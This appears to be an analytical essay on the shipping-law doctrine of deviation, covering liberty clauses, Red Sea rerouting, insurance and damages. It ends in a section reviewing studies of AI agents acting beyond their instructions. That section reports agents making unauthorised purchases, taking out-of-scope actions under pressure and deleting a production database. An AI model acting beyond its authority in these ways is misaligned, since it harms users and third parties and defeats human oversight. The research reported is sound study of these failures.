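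By the time of *Glynn v Margetson & Company* (1893), shipowners were using broader liberty clauses. The *Zena* loaded oranges at Malaga for Liverpool under a printed bill of lading. The bill gave her liberty to stay at any port in the Mediterranean, the Black Sea or the Adriatic, or on the coasts of Africa, Spain, Portugal, France and Britain, to deliver coal, cargo or passengers "or for any other purpose whatsoever". She first went about 350 miles up the east coast of Spain to Burriana to load more cargo, then turned back. The oranges reached Liverpool late and in poor condition.

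This clause named the coast of Spain, so it could not be dismissed as vague. The owners' counsel argued that such clauses benefited shippers by reducing freight, and that the form was well known in the trade. If the ship was in breach, he said, so was every steamer in the Mediterranean. The House of Lords nevertheless confined the clause to ports on the way from Malaga to Liverpool and upheld damages of £589. It held that a printed clause should not defeat "the main object and intent of the contract", which was to carry oranges to Liverpool.

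Counsel's point about freight was reasonable, since a shipper of iron ore might accept a roundabout voyage in return for a discount. But the *Zena*'s owners used the same printed form for everyone and filled in the port of loading by hand, so the form was little evidence of what this shipper of perishable fruit had accepted. The House of Lords still cited the decision in *The Starsin* (2003) for the principle that words the parties chose themselves carry more weight than printed ones.

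Shipowners kept adding words to their liberty clauses. The clause in *Connolly Shaw, Ltd. v. A/S. Det Nordenfjeldske D/S* (1934) allowed the ship to visit any place "although in a contrary direction", any number of times, "backwards or forwards". The ship was carrying lemons from Palermo to London, but before delivering them it went to Valencia for potatoes and then to Hull to unload the potatoes. After such wording, a cargo owner can no longer argue that the parties had only ports along the way in mind, but can still argue that they meant the lemons to arrive in a saleable state.

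### A clause for strikes

In the 1950s the House of Lords upheld a clause with a more drastic effect than the one in *Glynn*. The *Caspiana* had loaded timber in British Columbia for London and Hull. Dockers in both ports went on strike, so the carrier unloaded the timber in Hamburg and left its owner, Renton, to pay for storage there and for the rest of the journey. The carrier kept the full freight.

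According to the CMI Database's account of *Renton v Palmyra*, the bills of lading expressly allowed the master to unload at "any other safe and convenient port" if a strike would prevent the ship from unloading at her destination and leaving without delay. Doing so would count as fulfilling the contract. Renton, relying on *Leduc* and *Glynn*, argued that a clause letting the carrier unload at Hamburg defeated the contract's main object, which was to carry timber to London or Hull. The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords did not.

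Lord Morton saw no conflict between the promise and the clause. The carrier had promised to go to London or Hull unless certain events happened, and had agreed what it would do if they did. The voyage to Hamburg was one way of performing the contract, so it was not a deviation. Lord Tucker thought that both sides benefited from settling in advance what would happen in a strike.

Renton also argued that the Hague Rules made the clause void, because they require a carrier to "properly and carefully" carry and discharge the goods and do not let it contract out of that duty. The Lords answered that "properly" describes how a carrier must do its work, and that the contract decides where the ship must go.

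The oranges reached Liverpool, whereas the carrier never took the timber to England. Yet the strike clause survived, because it applied only if something happened that would stop the ship from unloading normally. The *Zena*'s owners could use their clause whenever they saw a profit in it, which made their promise to sail to Liverpool much less valuable. Lord Somervell added that in choosing a convenient port the master had to act reasonably and consider the cargo owner's convenience as well as the ship's. The strike clause therefore did not let the carrier leave the timber wherever was cheapest.

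So a liberty clause is most likely to work if it specifies the events that trigger it and what the carrier may do when they occur. A bare list of ports is weaker, however long, because a court will probably read it as covering only ports on the route. The carrier must also use the clause reasonably, and the clause must be in the carrier's contract with the claimant.

### Round the Cape

In November 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, announced that they would attack Israeli ships in the Red Sea, and later extended the attacks to other ships. In December container lines began sending ships round the Cape of Good Hope. According to Marine Link's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound*, the container capacity passing through the canal from early February 2024 to mid-2026 averaged 11 per cent of its 2023 level. Hill Dickinson's *Global shipping considers legal impact of Red Sea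 attacks* (2024) estimates that the Cape route adds roughly 14 to 25 days.

If a storm off South Africa ruined cargo on one of these voyages, the carrier's liability would depend on whether the diversion was justified. A carrier that relies on the Hague Rules has to show that the diversion was reasonable. Hill Dickinson writes that it must have been necessary for the safety of the ship or cargo, and that this depends on the ship's flag and cargo and can change quickly. "Necessary" may be too strict, since a prudent person also avoids dangers that might never have happened. But the risk did vary from ship to ship. Shearer, in *The Red Sea attacks*, an article for a shipowners' insurer, notes that the early attacks seemed to be limited to ships with some link to Israel. By mid-December, about half of the ships attacked had no clear link. A ship with no such link therefore had a stronger case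 for avoiding the area in January than in November, although even in January the Houthis did not attack most of the ships that passed.

Many charterparties contain a war risks clause. Under VOYWAR, a standard clause published by the shipping association BIMCO, an owner that has already loaded the cargo may take another route if, in its reasonable judgement, the ship, crew or cargo may be exposed to war risks. The owner may charge extra freight if the new route is more than 100 miles longer. The clause is similar to the strike clause in *Renton* because it specifies both the danger and the consequence. According to Shearer, English courts require the owner to act in good faith, make "all necessary enquiries" and reach an objectively reasonable decision. Hill Dickinson notes that the clause does not automatically become part of the bill of lading, so a carrier with a complete defence against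 its charterer may have to rely on the Hague Rules against the cargo owner.

Lloyd's List's *‘Little clear guidance’ on lawful deviation from Red Sea rerouting, lawyers warn* reports that, early in the crisis, lawyers found few cases to guide them. One, at Steamship Mutual, thought a master who chose the longer route on reasonable grounds was unlikely to have deviated. The shipowners' liability insurers had also agreed to be fairly flexible about cover for ships that went by the Cape. This reassured carriers, but the insurers' agreement does not bind cargo owners or courts.

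By 2025 most container ships were going round the Cape, which arguably gave a container line a simpler defence. In *Reardon Smith* the usual route was the one that ships of that kind on that trade actually took, so a carrier that went round the Cape might not have deviated at all, unless its contract named Suez. It is less clear how long a wartime practice has to last before it counts as usual.

### Risks the parties already knew about

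The charterparty of the *Polar*, the tanker that Somali pirates held for ten months, named Suez. Her route therefore went through the Gulf of Aden, which everyone in shipping knew to be dangerous in 2010. The charterparty also had a war risks clause that covered piracy. If it appeared that the ship might be exposed to such risks, the owner could take a longer route without this counting as a deviation.

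The owner did not use that right, and the ship sailed into the Gulf. Whether the owner could have refused came up only because of an argument about insurance. The cargo side said that the owner had an absolute veto over dangerous waters and had chosen to go ahead with extra insurance, which the charterer had agreed to help pay for. In their view, the owner should therefore claim the ransom from its insurers and not from the cargo side.

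In the judgment published by the National Archives, Lord Hamblen held that the owner had no such veto. The parties had priced the voyage via Suez and agreed detailed terms for the Gulf. The charterer would pay up to $40,000 towards extra insurance and up to $20,000 in crew bonuses, and the parties would share the cost of waiting for an escort. Neither the owner nor the master could then say they had "changed their mind" about a risk they had known about from the start. They might still have used the clause if a different kind of war risk had appeared, or if piracy had increased so much that the danger was "qualitatively different".

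Lord Hamblen drew support from *The Product Star* (1993), in which a shipowner had agreed to trade to the Arabian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war and then refused to send its ship to a port there. The danger was no greater than when the parties signed the charter, so the refusal was a serious breach of contract. Counsel for the cargo side in the *Polar* case objected that this approach gave too little weight to the danger to life, and that it would be hard to tell when a risk had changed enough. Lord Hamblen thought that a new kind of risk would be easy to recognise, and that an extreme increase in an existing risk would be reasonably easy to recognise too.

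He was probably right about new kinds of risk but optimistic about increases in existing ones. Missiles are plainly a different danger from pirates in small boats. But if pirates seized five ships one year and fifteen the next, lawyers could argue at length about whether the danger had changed in kind or only in degree.

The ruling also affected the cargo owner. The bills of lading had adopted the charterparty's "terms and conditions, liberties and exceptions", which, according to the press summary of the judgment, included the war risks clauses because they concerned the ship's route. The bills also incorporated the special terms for the Gulf. A bill of lading holder can therefore be bound by the shipowner's right to change route, but it also benefits from any limits on that right.

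Under the ruling, the date of the contract matters a great deal in the Red Sea. Marine Link's *UK Supreme Court Piracy Ruling Gives Guidance on War Risk Provisions* (2024) observed that most of the charterparties then in use there predated the Houthi attacks, so owners could argue that the risk had changed. An owner that agreed in 2025 to go by Suez, at a price that reflected the attacks, would find that much harder to argue. *The Polar* was about a clause and did not decide what counts as reasonable under the Hague Rules. But Lord Atkin's prudent person has to consider the contract, so a promise to accept a known danger should count against the carrier under the Rules too.

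### The return to Suez

No reported English judgment appears to have addressed yet whether a diversion round the Cape was an unjustified deviation, perhaps partly because arbitrators hear many shipping disputes in private. Sands' *On the Horizon*, a law firm's digest of shipping cases, identifies *The Rubymar* (March 2025) as the first Commercial Court decision to arise from the Red Sea conflict. That case was a dispute between an insurer and a shipping company.

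Two decisions from 2026 deal with related clauses. In *Tonzip Maritime Ltd v 2Rivers Pte Ltd* (2026), shipowners had refused to load a cargo of Russian oil because of the risk of sanctions. Coldrick's *Sanctions and risk avoidance clauses in the Court of Appeal* reports that the court held that a clause in the charterparty entitled them to refuse. In August the High Court considered *The Grande Island*, about a ship carrying wheat that had left a Nigerian anchorage for fear of pirates. Solicitors Journal's *High Court dismisses off-hire appeal in Olam International v Pacific Basin Supramax* reports that the charterer had to keep paying for the ship, even though the parties had deleted some of the standard piracy clause. Neither case was about a cargo owner who lost goods on a longer route, but both show that a shipowner that avoids a danger can keep its rights against the charterer if the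 contract puts the risk on the charterer.

Container ships have meanwhile been returning to the Suez Canal. Marine Link dates the change from July 2026, when Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd announced that one of their joint services would return to the canal. In the first half of October, 36 per cent of the container capacity using either the canal or the Cape went through the canal, compared with 80 per cent before the attacks. The share was higher for the trade between the Far East and Europe, where services using the Red Sea accounted for 63 per cent of capacity between mid-September and mid-October, according to Ship & Bunker's *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal*. Hapag-Lloyd's chief executive said on 1 December that he expected a full return in the first quarter of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hapag-Lloyd targets full Suez return in early 2027*.

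The usual route for that trade may therefore have changed twice in three years. A carrier that still goes round the Cape can no longer rely only on what other carriers do, and may have to justify its choice for each ship. A cargo owner might also argue that carriers have profited from the long route, since it tied up ships and kept freight rates high. That is weak evidence about any particular voyage, because one ship's diversion hardly affects the market and uses extra fuel and time.

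The danger has not gone away either. gCaptain's *Container Shipping Returns to Suez Despite Rising Red Sea Risks* (2026) reported in September that Houthi advances around Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, were raising new concerns. If a shipowner agreed that month to go by Suez and the attacks resumed during loading, the owner would argue that a live missile campaign is qualitatively different from the threat of one. The charterer would reply that this was the risk they had both read about when they signed. The owner probably has the better argument under the test in *The Polar*, but a contract that said what would happen if the attacks resumed would avoid the dispute.

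## Whether the reasons for the strict rule still hold

The strict rule dates from a time when a detour could end a cargo owner's insurance without the owner knowing, and when people ashore seldom knew where a ship was. Insurers have since rewritten their standard terms, and shipowners can now track their ships almost continuously. Supporters of the rule can argue that carriers need a penalty to keep to the promised route. That argument depends less on those past conditions, and economists have worked out how large such a penalty should be.

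### Cargo insurance after a detour

The insurance problem comes from *Marine Insurance Act 1906, Section 46*, which ends the cover when a ship deviates without excuse. The section defines deviation much as the law of carriage does, and a plan to deviate is not enough to end the cover. The insurer therefore still pays for a loss that happened before the ship left its course, but not for one that happened afterwards.

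According to i-law's *Marine Insurance*, a practitioners' text, the insurer is released from liability because the ship is making a different voyage from the insured one, whether or not the danger has increased. The Marine Insurance Act 1906 applies equally to shipowners insuring their own vessels, who control the route, and to cargo owners, who usually do not. *Marine Insurance Act 1906, Section 49* excuses a deviation caused by circumstances beyond the control of "the master and his employer", but contains no similar excuse for a cargo owner that had no say. According to the practitioners' text, such an owner can claim against whoever caused it to lose the insurance. The strict rule gives the cargo owner a generous claim of that kind.

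The England and Wales Court of Appeal's decision in *Nima SARL v The Deves Insurance Public Company Ltd* (2002) shows how harsh the Act can be to an innocent cargo owner. In March 1999 a ship under the name *Prestrioka* left Thailand for Dakar with about 5,500 tonnes of rice worth some €1.5 million. The buyer, a company in Mali, had the benefit of an all-risks policy. The rice never arrived, and investigators concluded that the *Prestrioka* was a phantom ship, an unregistered vessel that criminals use to steal cargo.

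The insurer relied on section 44 of the Act, under which cover never begins if the ship sails for a destination other than the one in the policy. The buyer replied that its cover had begun earlier, when the rice left the warehouse. The court held that a warehouse clause only extends the cover for the insured voyage, so it provides no cover if that voyage never takes place. The evidence indicated that the ship had been bound for India from the start, and the buyer had no real prospect of recovering anything.

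In *The Prestrioka*, which was not decided under section 46, Lord Justice Potter contrasted the facts with those of a ship that sails for the right port but is intended to deviate on the way. Cover then begins, and section 46 ends it when the ship leaves her route. In either situation, though, a cargo owner can lose its insurance through a decision it knew nothing about.

Most cargo owners can now avoid this result by contract. Lloyd's *Cargo Claims and Recoveries* (2019), a training manual, describes the Institute Cargo Clauses as the usual terms in the London market, and insurers around the world use or closely copy them. In the widest version, i-law's *Institute Cargo Clauses (A)* (2009), clause 8.3 keeps the insurance in force during "any deviation", whether or not it is justified. Under clause 10.2, which covers what happened to the buyer of the rice, the insurance still counts as having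 begun if the ship sails for another destination without the cargo owner's knowledge. The *Prestrioka* policy used older wording that dealt only with a change of destination by the insured party. The Lloyd's manual predicted that policies on the 1982 and 2009 clauses would exist side by side, so some buyers may still have the weaker protection.

The UK's Insurance Act 2015 did not rewrite section 46. The current UK text matches the wording in the Irish Statute Book's *Marine Insurance Act, 1906* (1906). It is less clear whether the 2015 Act's general provisions restrict an insurer that relies on the section, though this does not matter to a cargo owner whose policy includes clause 8.3. If the insurer is released from liability because the ship is on a different voyage, a reform aimed at breaches unrelated to the loss might not help the owner.

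In the earlier example, a ship carrying 20 insured crates hit a charted rock a week after an unauthorised call. If the crates' policy is on the (A) clauses, the insurer pays the owner $200,000 despite the call, and may then sue the carrier in the owner's name. The insurer recovers its $200,000 under the strict rule, but nothing if deviation is an ordinary breach, because the contract excuses negligent navigation. The owner is paid in both cases, so the rule mainly decides whether the cargo's insurer or the carrier's insurer bears the loss.

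Supporters of the strict rule can reply that some cargo owners have no insurance, or a policy without these clauses, and that a carrier should not escape liability because its customer was prudent. The Institute clauses themselves provide that the insurance shall not benefit the carrier. But an owner without insurance lost no cover through the detour, and others chose narrow cover to save money. The cheaper (C) clauses, for example, do not cover a package that stevedores drop while unloading, whether or not the ship has deviated. If the strict rule makes the carrier pay for that package, the owner receives protection it never bought. The insurance argument now supports at most a claim for the value of lost cover, by the few owners who lose it.

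### The carrier's own insurance

Carriers insure their own liability for cargo with mutual associations called P&I ("protection and indemnity") clubs, whose rules often restrict cover after a deviation. Maritime Mutual, a liability insurer, warned shipowners in a circular that rerouting to avoid the Red Sea or the Panama Canal could deprive them of their Hague-Visby defences. Its members must notify the managers in writing, preferably before the ship deviates. The managers then either confirm the cover or arrange additional insurance at the member's expense. A member that does not notify them may lose its cover.

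The strict rule can therefore give the cargo owner a larger claim against a carrier that has just lost the means to pay it. This matters in shipping because the company that owns a vessel often owns little else. A $200,000 judgment against such a company may be worth less than $28,800 from a carrier that still has its liability limit and its insurance.

A carrier that plans ahead can buy protection. West P&I's *Deviation Cover* offers insurance for events such as a detour to load fuel for the ship's next voyage. The Standard Club's *Cargo deviation clause 2021* (2021) covers some cargo liabilities that the club's ordinary rules exclude, though normally only if the member cannot recover the money elsewhere. If the charterer wants the detour, BIMCO's *Liberty and Deviation Clause for Contracts of Carriage 2010* (2010) requires the charterer to indemnify the shipowner against claims by cargo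 owners. The shipowner may also ask for proof that the charterer has suitable insurance before agreeing to the detour.

Terms like these turn the extra liability into a cost that the carrier can compare with what it saves by the detour. That cost may still deter the carrier, but only if the premium reflects the risk and the carrier reports the detour.

### Proving what would have happened

The argument from proof is that the carrier has the evidence and the cargo owner does not. If nobody can say whether a storm would have caught the ship on her proper route, an owner who has to prove causation in the ordinary way loses. The owner wins under *Hain*, but also under Tindal's reversed burden in *Davis v Garrett*, so the strict rule changes the outcome only when the carrier can prove that its detour did not cause the loss.

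Sea carriers already work with a reversed burden of proof. The last exception to liability in the Hague-Visby Rules covers any cause not already listed that arises without fault, and a carrier relying on it must prove that neither its own fault nor its employees' contributed to the loss. A rule requiring a deviating carrier to prove that its detour was harmless would therefore be familiar to shipping lawyers.

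Even that rule may need a better justification than its history. Dempster, in *The Confusion of Incidents of Common Carriage with Incidents of Deviation*, argues that the carrier in *Davis* was a common carrier, and that later judges overlooked this and applied the strict duties of common carriers to shipowners who should not have been subject to them. If he is right, *Davis* has little bearing on other carriers. But the carrier would still employ the witnesses, which is the practical reason for putting the burden on it.

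A better answer from the strict side is that those witnesses may lie. Proving the fraud in *The Prestrioka* took three years and some luck. During the voyage, a man signing as "Eddy" sent faxes from an office in Penang, reporting delays, then an engine failure, and finally that the ship was drifting south in rough seas. The judge at the first hearing, in 2001, found all this suspicious but could not rule out an honest explanation.

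The insurer then obtained weather records, which showed light southerly winds and slight seas off South Africa, where the ship was supposed to be. Those winds would have pushed her north. The insurer also found a Burmese crewman, Mr Aung, through the captain who had recruited him. Aung said that the ship had gone to India, changed her name on the way and finally unloaded in Dubai. His passport contained a departure stamp with the ship's name and the date she sailed.

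In *The Tasman Pioneer* the master, Captain Hernandez, lied about an accident. In May 2001 the ship was behind schedule on a voyage from Yokohama to Busan. To save 30 to 40 minutes, he took a narrow channel between an island and the Japanese mainland, at night and in a gale. The radar picture disappeared, and the ship struck rocks at about 15 knots. According to Baragwanath and colleagues in the New Zealand Court of Appeal, he steamed on for about two and a half hours before anchoring and reporting to the owners' agents. He told the crew to say that the ship had hit a floating object on the usual route, and had the second mate replace the real course on the chart with a false one. The coastguard heard about the ship from a passing vessel.

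Yet the trial judge worked out what would have happened if the master had told the truth, despite the master's efforts to conceal the facts. Salvage tugs were on standby nearby, and the salvage work would have started five or six hours earlier. From the tugs' pumping capacity and photographs taken at known times, the judge found that the salvors would probably have kept the water below the deck cargo. Under *Hain*, courts do not have to answer this kind of question.

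Satellite tracking would have made both investigations easier. Most large merchant ships now carry transmitters that broadcast their identity and position, and satellites can pick up the signals far from land. A reliable track would have placed the *Prestrioka* near India while Eddy was reporting her off South Africa. It would also have shown the *Tasman Pioneer* in the channel, regardless of what the second mate drew on the chart. Tracks are less useful against organised criminals, who can switch off a transmitter or send false positions.

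A ship's track proves that she left her route and when, but not why the master turned, and it only partly helps to show whether the loss would have happened anyway. A court can compare the ship's actual position with where she would have been, then check the weather there and how other ships fared. That may be enough if a storm caused the loss, but it is little help in deciding whether a tired officer would have failed to see the same rock a day earlier. In such cases the result still depends on who bears the burden of proof, which is a reason to keep it on the carrier, but not to ignore any evidence the carrier has.

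Constant communication could also weaken the protection cargo owners have under *Hain*. On Hand's reasoning in the *Tregenna* litigation, silence during the voyage can waive a deviation, but in 1930 few owners would have known of one in time to object. A trader that sees on a tracking screen that the ship has left its route may now have to object promptly or lose the right to rely on the deviation. Merely having access to a tracking service should not be enough to make silence a waiver.

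### How large a penalty should be

Suppose a carrier can save money by making a detour and has an even chance of escaping liability for it. If it has to pay only for the harm the detour causes when it is held liable, it will ignore half of that harm when deciding whether to make the detour. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that damages should ordinarily exceed the harm if, and only if, the wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

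The addition should make the carrier's expected payment equal the harm. Let H be the harm and p the chance that the carrier has to pay. If the court awards damages D, the carrier expects to pay p × D, which equals H when D = H / p. If the carrier has an even chance of not having to pay, the court should award twice the harm. The carrier then makes the detour only if its saving exceeds the full harm to everyone else.

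The strict rule also makes the carrier liable for losses unrelated to the detour. Suppose the ship's cargo is worth $20 million, and there is a 1 per cent chance that an accident covered by the exceptions will destroy it later in the voyage. If the cargo owners have an even chance of discovering the detour and being able to rely on it, the strict rule adds $100,000 to the carrier's expected liability. The table compares a detour that causes expected harm of $20,000 with one that causes $80,000.

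| | Harm of $20,000 | Harm of $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Net effect on carrier and cargo owners together | Gain of $30,000 | Loss of $30,000 |
| Carrier's expected cost under ordinary damages | $10,000, so it makes the detour | $40,000, so it makes the detour |
| Carrier's expected cost under the strict rule | $110,000, so it keeps to the route | $140,000, so it keeps to the route |
| Carrier's expected cost under scaled damages | $20,000 (half of $40,000), so it makes the detour | $80,000 (half of $160,000), so it keeps to the route |

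Ordinary damages allow the harmful detour, and the strict rule prevents the worthwhile one. Only scaled damages give the right result in both columns.

The strict rule also doesn't always stop the harmful detour. If the cargo is worth $1 million instead of $20 million, the rule adds only $5,000 to what the carrier expects to pay. The carrier then expects to pay $45,000 for a detour that does $80,000 of harm, and still gains $5,000. The expected penalty also shrinks as the voyage goes on, because less time remains for an unrelated accident, so an unauthorised port call on the last day may cost the carrier almost nothing.

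Supporters of the rule can say that the carrier in the first column should ask permission. It could offer the cargo owner $35,000 to accept $20,000 of expected harm, and each side would gain $15,000. The threat of losing the whole contract gives the carrier a reason to make the offer. This works well for a tanker with one cargo owner, and shipowners and charterers make similar arrangements in the BIMCO clause. It won't work for a container ship carrying goods for thousands of owners, or when traders are still selling the bill of lading while the ship is at sea.

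They can also object that no court knows p. Scaled damages would also need a change in the law, because English courts do not ordinarily award punitive damages for breach of contract. These are fair points, but a judge who estimated p badly would probably still do better than a rule that ties the penalty to the value of the cargo and the date of the detour.

Another possible remedy is to make the carrier hand over what it saved. In a separate paper, Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability based on harm is generally better, because courts make mistakes. If a court values a $50,000 saving at $45,000, the carrier keeps $5,000 and has a reason to deviate even when the harm is $80,000. If the court instead underestimates the $80,000 of harm by 10 per cent, the carrier faces a bill of $72,000 and stays on its route. (Both figures assume that the carrier is certain to pay.)

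Tracking weakens the case for any extra penalty, since it makes detours more likely to be discovered. If p, the chance that the carrier pays, is nine-tenths, the right award for $80,000 of harm is about $88,900. But p can be low even when detours are discovered, because a cargo owner may know about one and still not sue. If a day's delay costs 2,000 owners $40 each, the total harm is $80,000 and none of them will hire a lawyer. The strict rule does not solve this, because it helps only owners who happen to suffer a loss later.

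The size of the penalty also should not depend on how badly the carrier behaved. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should add punitive damages to deter even conduct that was not outrageous, if the wrongdoer has escaped liability before. He criticises enormous awards based only on moral offence. On this approach, a detour that an owner would seldom discover deserves a larger multiple of damages than an open one, even if the open one looks more brazen.

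### Who pays for the master's choice

These calculations all treat the carrier as one decision-maker. On the *Tasman Pioneer*, the master chose the channel and hid the grounding, apparently to protect his own position. The cargo owners, who valued their goods at more than NZ$20 million, sued the company that had contracted to carry them.

The company lost in the High Court because the master had not acted in good faith. It lost again in the Court of Appeal, where the majority thought that behaviour so "outrageous" could not count as navigating or managing the ship. It won in the Supreme Court of New Zealand, which held in *Tasman Orient Line CV v New Zealand China Clays Limited and Others* (2010) that the Hague-Visby exception covers any act of the master in navigating or managing the ship, however culpable, unless it amounts to barratry. Barratry here means that he intended to cause damage,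 or was reckless and knew that damage would probably result. The cargo owners had alleged that the master acted to save himself from blame, which the company accepted, but they had not alleged barratry.

So the cargo owners, or their insurers, bore the whole loss. A note on the judgment in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly was titled *Carriers 2—Common Sense 0*. The court reasoned that the Rules make carriers responsible for matters within their direct control, such as the condition of the ship when she sails, and leave the cargo owner's insurance to cover the crew's mistakes at sea.

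The court did not decide the case on deviation, perhaps because the company's terms let it choose any route. If the shortcut had been an unjustified deviation, the strict rule would have reversed the result and made the company pay for the cargo. But the master still would not have paid under the contract. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about punitive damages against corporations, which often fall on shareholders and customers without further punishing the employees at fault.

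Supporters of the strict rule can answer, with some justification, that a company that has to pay will supervise its masters better. The trial judge found that Captain Hernandez took the channel to keep to schedule, as the ship's managers required, and the managers could have allowed more time. The Supreme Court stressed that the company had not known of his decision and that there was no evidence of a practice of using the channel. But a company that can watch its ships on a screen would find it harder to say that it cannot control a master's route.

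A heavier penalty might also have encouraged concealment. On the trial judge's findings, the owners lost their deck cargo because of the master's concealment. Admitting that he had left the usual route would have been still more damaging if it had exposed his employer to a claim for the entire cargo. A master who fears for his job then has more reason to stay silent, and if masters hide their detours more often, p falls and the penalty deters less. Companies can reduce this problem by treating a promptly reported detour more leniently than a concealed one. The strict rule does not make that distinction, because the carrier loses its exceptions as soon as the ship leaves her route, whatever the master reports afterwards.

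## How AI agents depart from their instructions

Cargo owners usually learn of a detour after it has happened, and people who use AI agents often learn of departures from their instructions afterwards too. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act for a user over several steps, for example to search files, send email or pay for goods. Sometimes it takes an out-of-scope action, one that its instructions and permissions did not authorise. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. The agent bought a dozen and charged about $31 to his card.

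It is hard to say how often AI agents depart from their instructions. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 count complaints, test runs and publicised incidents, but none of those counts gives a failure rate for ordinary use.

### Complaints on Reddit

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, many of them about coding. They used a language model to pick out posts in which an agent had handled delegated work in a way the user did not expect. They excluded general complaints and tasks that were simply too hard for the agent. This left 4,367 posts, fewer than 3 per cent of the total. Some posts described several failures, so the researchers counted 6,623 failures, which they divided into 23 categories.

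In 498 of these (7.5 per cent), the agent had done work outside its task, which the study calls unsanctioned scope expansion. In another 276 (4.2 per cent), it had taken a consequential action without asking for confirmation. The opposite complaint, that the agent had asked when it should have carried on, came up 81 times (1.2 per cent).

The percentages are shares of reported failures, so 7.5 per cent does not mean that agents exceed their instructions in 7.5 per cent of tasks. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many tasks people delegated and how many failures they never posted about. If each of the 82,951 users who posted had delegated 100 tasks, the 498 reports would be 0.006 per cent of all tasks. If, in addition, only one overreach in a thousand led to a report, the true rate would be 6 per cent. Both assumptions are invented, and the Reddit data cannot show which rate is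 closer to the truth.

The count is probably too low. When the researchers checked the language model against human readers on 95 posts, the model missed about a third of the failures the readers found, though about 95 per cent of the failures it flagged were real.

Complaints also depend on what people notice and think worth posting. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many of its raters had experienced it. Excessive flattery or apology, for example, made up 1.3 per cent of the Reddit failures, but 13 of its 16 raters had experienced it. Participants also tended to think that the most serious failures, including acting without permission, were the hardest to spot.

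Complaints about agents that failed to ask outnumbered complaints about needless questions by more than three to one. This is only weak evidence that agents ask too little, because few people post about minor annoyances, and the survey participants gave needless questions an average severity of 1.9 out of 5, one of the lowest scores.

### A test with boundaries fixed in advance

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, avoided the missing denominator by setting the tasks themselves. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority, and changed the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent to create 286 tasks in a simulated environment.

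For each task, the researchers wrote down the user's instruction, what counted as finishing the job, and one or more actions that the user had not authorised. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but not post there from the user's account. The software does not stop the agent from posting, because the researchers are testing whether it stays within its authority when nothing forces it to. The agent can always finish the job without exceeding that authority. It can also send questions to a simulated user, who replies only when contacted and refuses any proposal outside the agent's authority.

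The study covered four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each ran at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). In 1,315 of the 6,864 runs, or 19.2 per cent, the agent took at least one of the unauthorised actions. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent, depending on the model, effort and harness.

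Agents exceeded their authority in 19.1 per cent of completed runs, so finishing the job did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. It lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent but raised it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent.

Every task contained one of 14 "triggers", or sources of pressure. Five were in the user's instructions or settings, such as a request with a vague scope. The other nine came from the agent's surroundings, such as an unrelated but urgent item next to the one it was working on. Two of those nine were malicious, for example a forged approval planted by an outsider. The study doesn't give a rate for each trigger, but it compares 87 pairs of tasks, each with one task under ordinary pressure and one under malicious pressure. Agents went out of scope in 23.5 per cent of runs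 under ordinary pressure and 17.6 per cent under malicious pressure. Developers may have trained their models more to resist planted instructions than ordinary pressure.

Whether the unauthorised action would cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach or lost money, made little difference to how often agents took it. In 91 other pairs, they took it in 17.9 per cent of runs when it would cause such harm and in 20.8 per cent when it would not, a gap that could be due to chance.

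Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Their data do not support this for ordinary use, because every task is derived from a known failure and includes a temptation. The test may also understate the problem, because it counts only the unauthorised actions that the researchers listed in advance. It also limits each run to about five minutes and 35 turns, so it would miss trouble that builds up over days. An AI model judged the runs, though a human checker agreed with it on authorisation in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

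Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs, ranging from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. They went out of scope in 14.0 per cent of those runs, compared with 21.6 per cent of the rest. This does not prove that asking prevents overreach, because agents may ask more often in tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked something and went out of scope, it asked only after its first unauthorised action.

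The benchmark does not measure excessive caution. It does not record whether a question was necessary, so an agent that asked about every step could score very well if it finished in time. In 431 runs the agent stayed within its authority but did not finish. This count does not measure excessive caution either, because many of those runs reached the step limit.

### What changes as autonomy rises

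Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures, which they copied in June 2026. They classed 453 as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each contribution the system made, and 242 as high autonomy, meaning the system acted on its own between points of human involvement. They then sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, some of which overlap, and found all 12 at both levels of autonomy.

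The most common type was "boundary violation", in which the agent did more, or reached further, than the user thought they had asked it to. It appeared in 170 low-autonomy and 91 high-autonomy incidents, about 38 per cent of each group. But people could see the problem and had no real chance to intervene in only 6 of all low-autonomy incidents (about 1 per cent), compared with 54 of all high-autonomy incidents (22 per cent).

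The researchers draw no conclusions from these differences, because the databases contain only what journalists and others chose to report. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the comparison is partly between old and new systems. Individual cases still fit the contrast. At low autonomy, overreach usually spoils a single output. When a student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, but she could see this at once and discard the picture. At high autonomy, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

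High-autonomy failures can also affect people who have never used the agent. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

### Four causes

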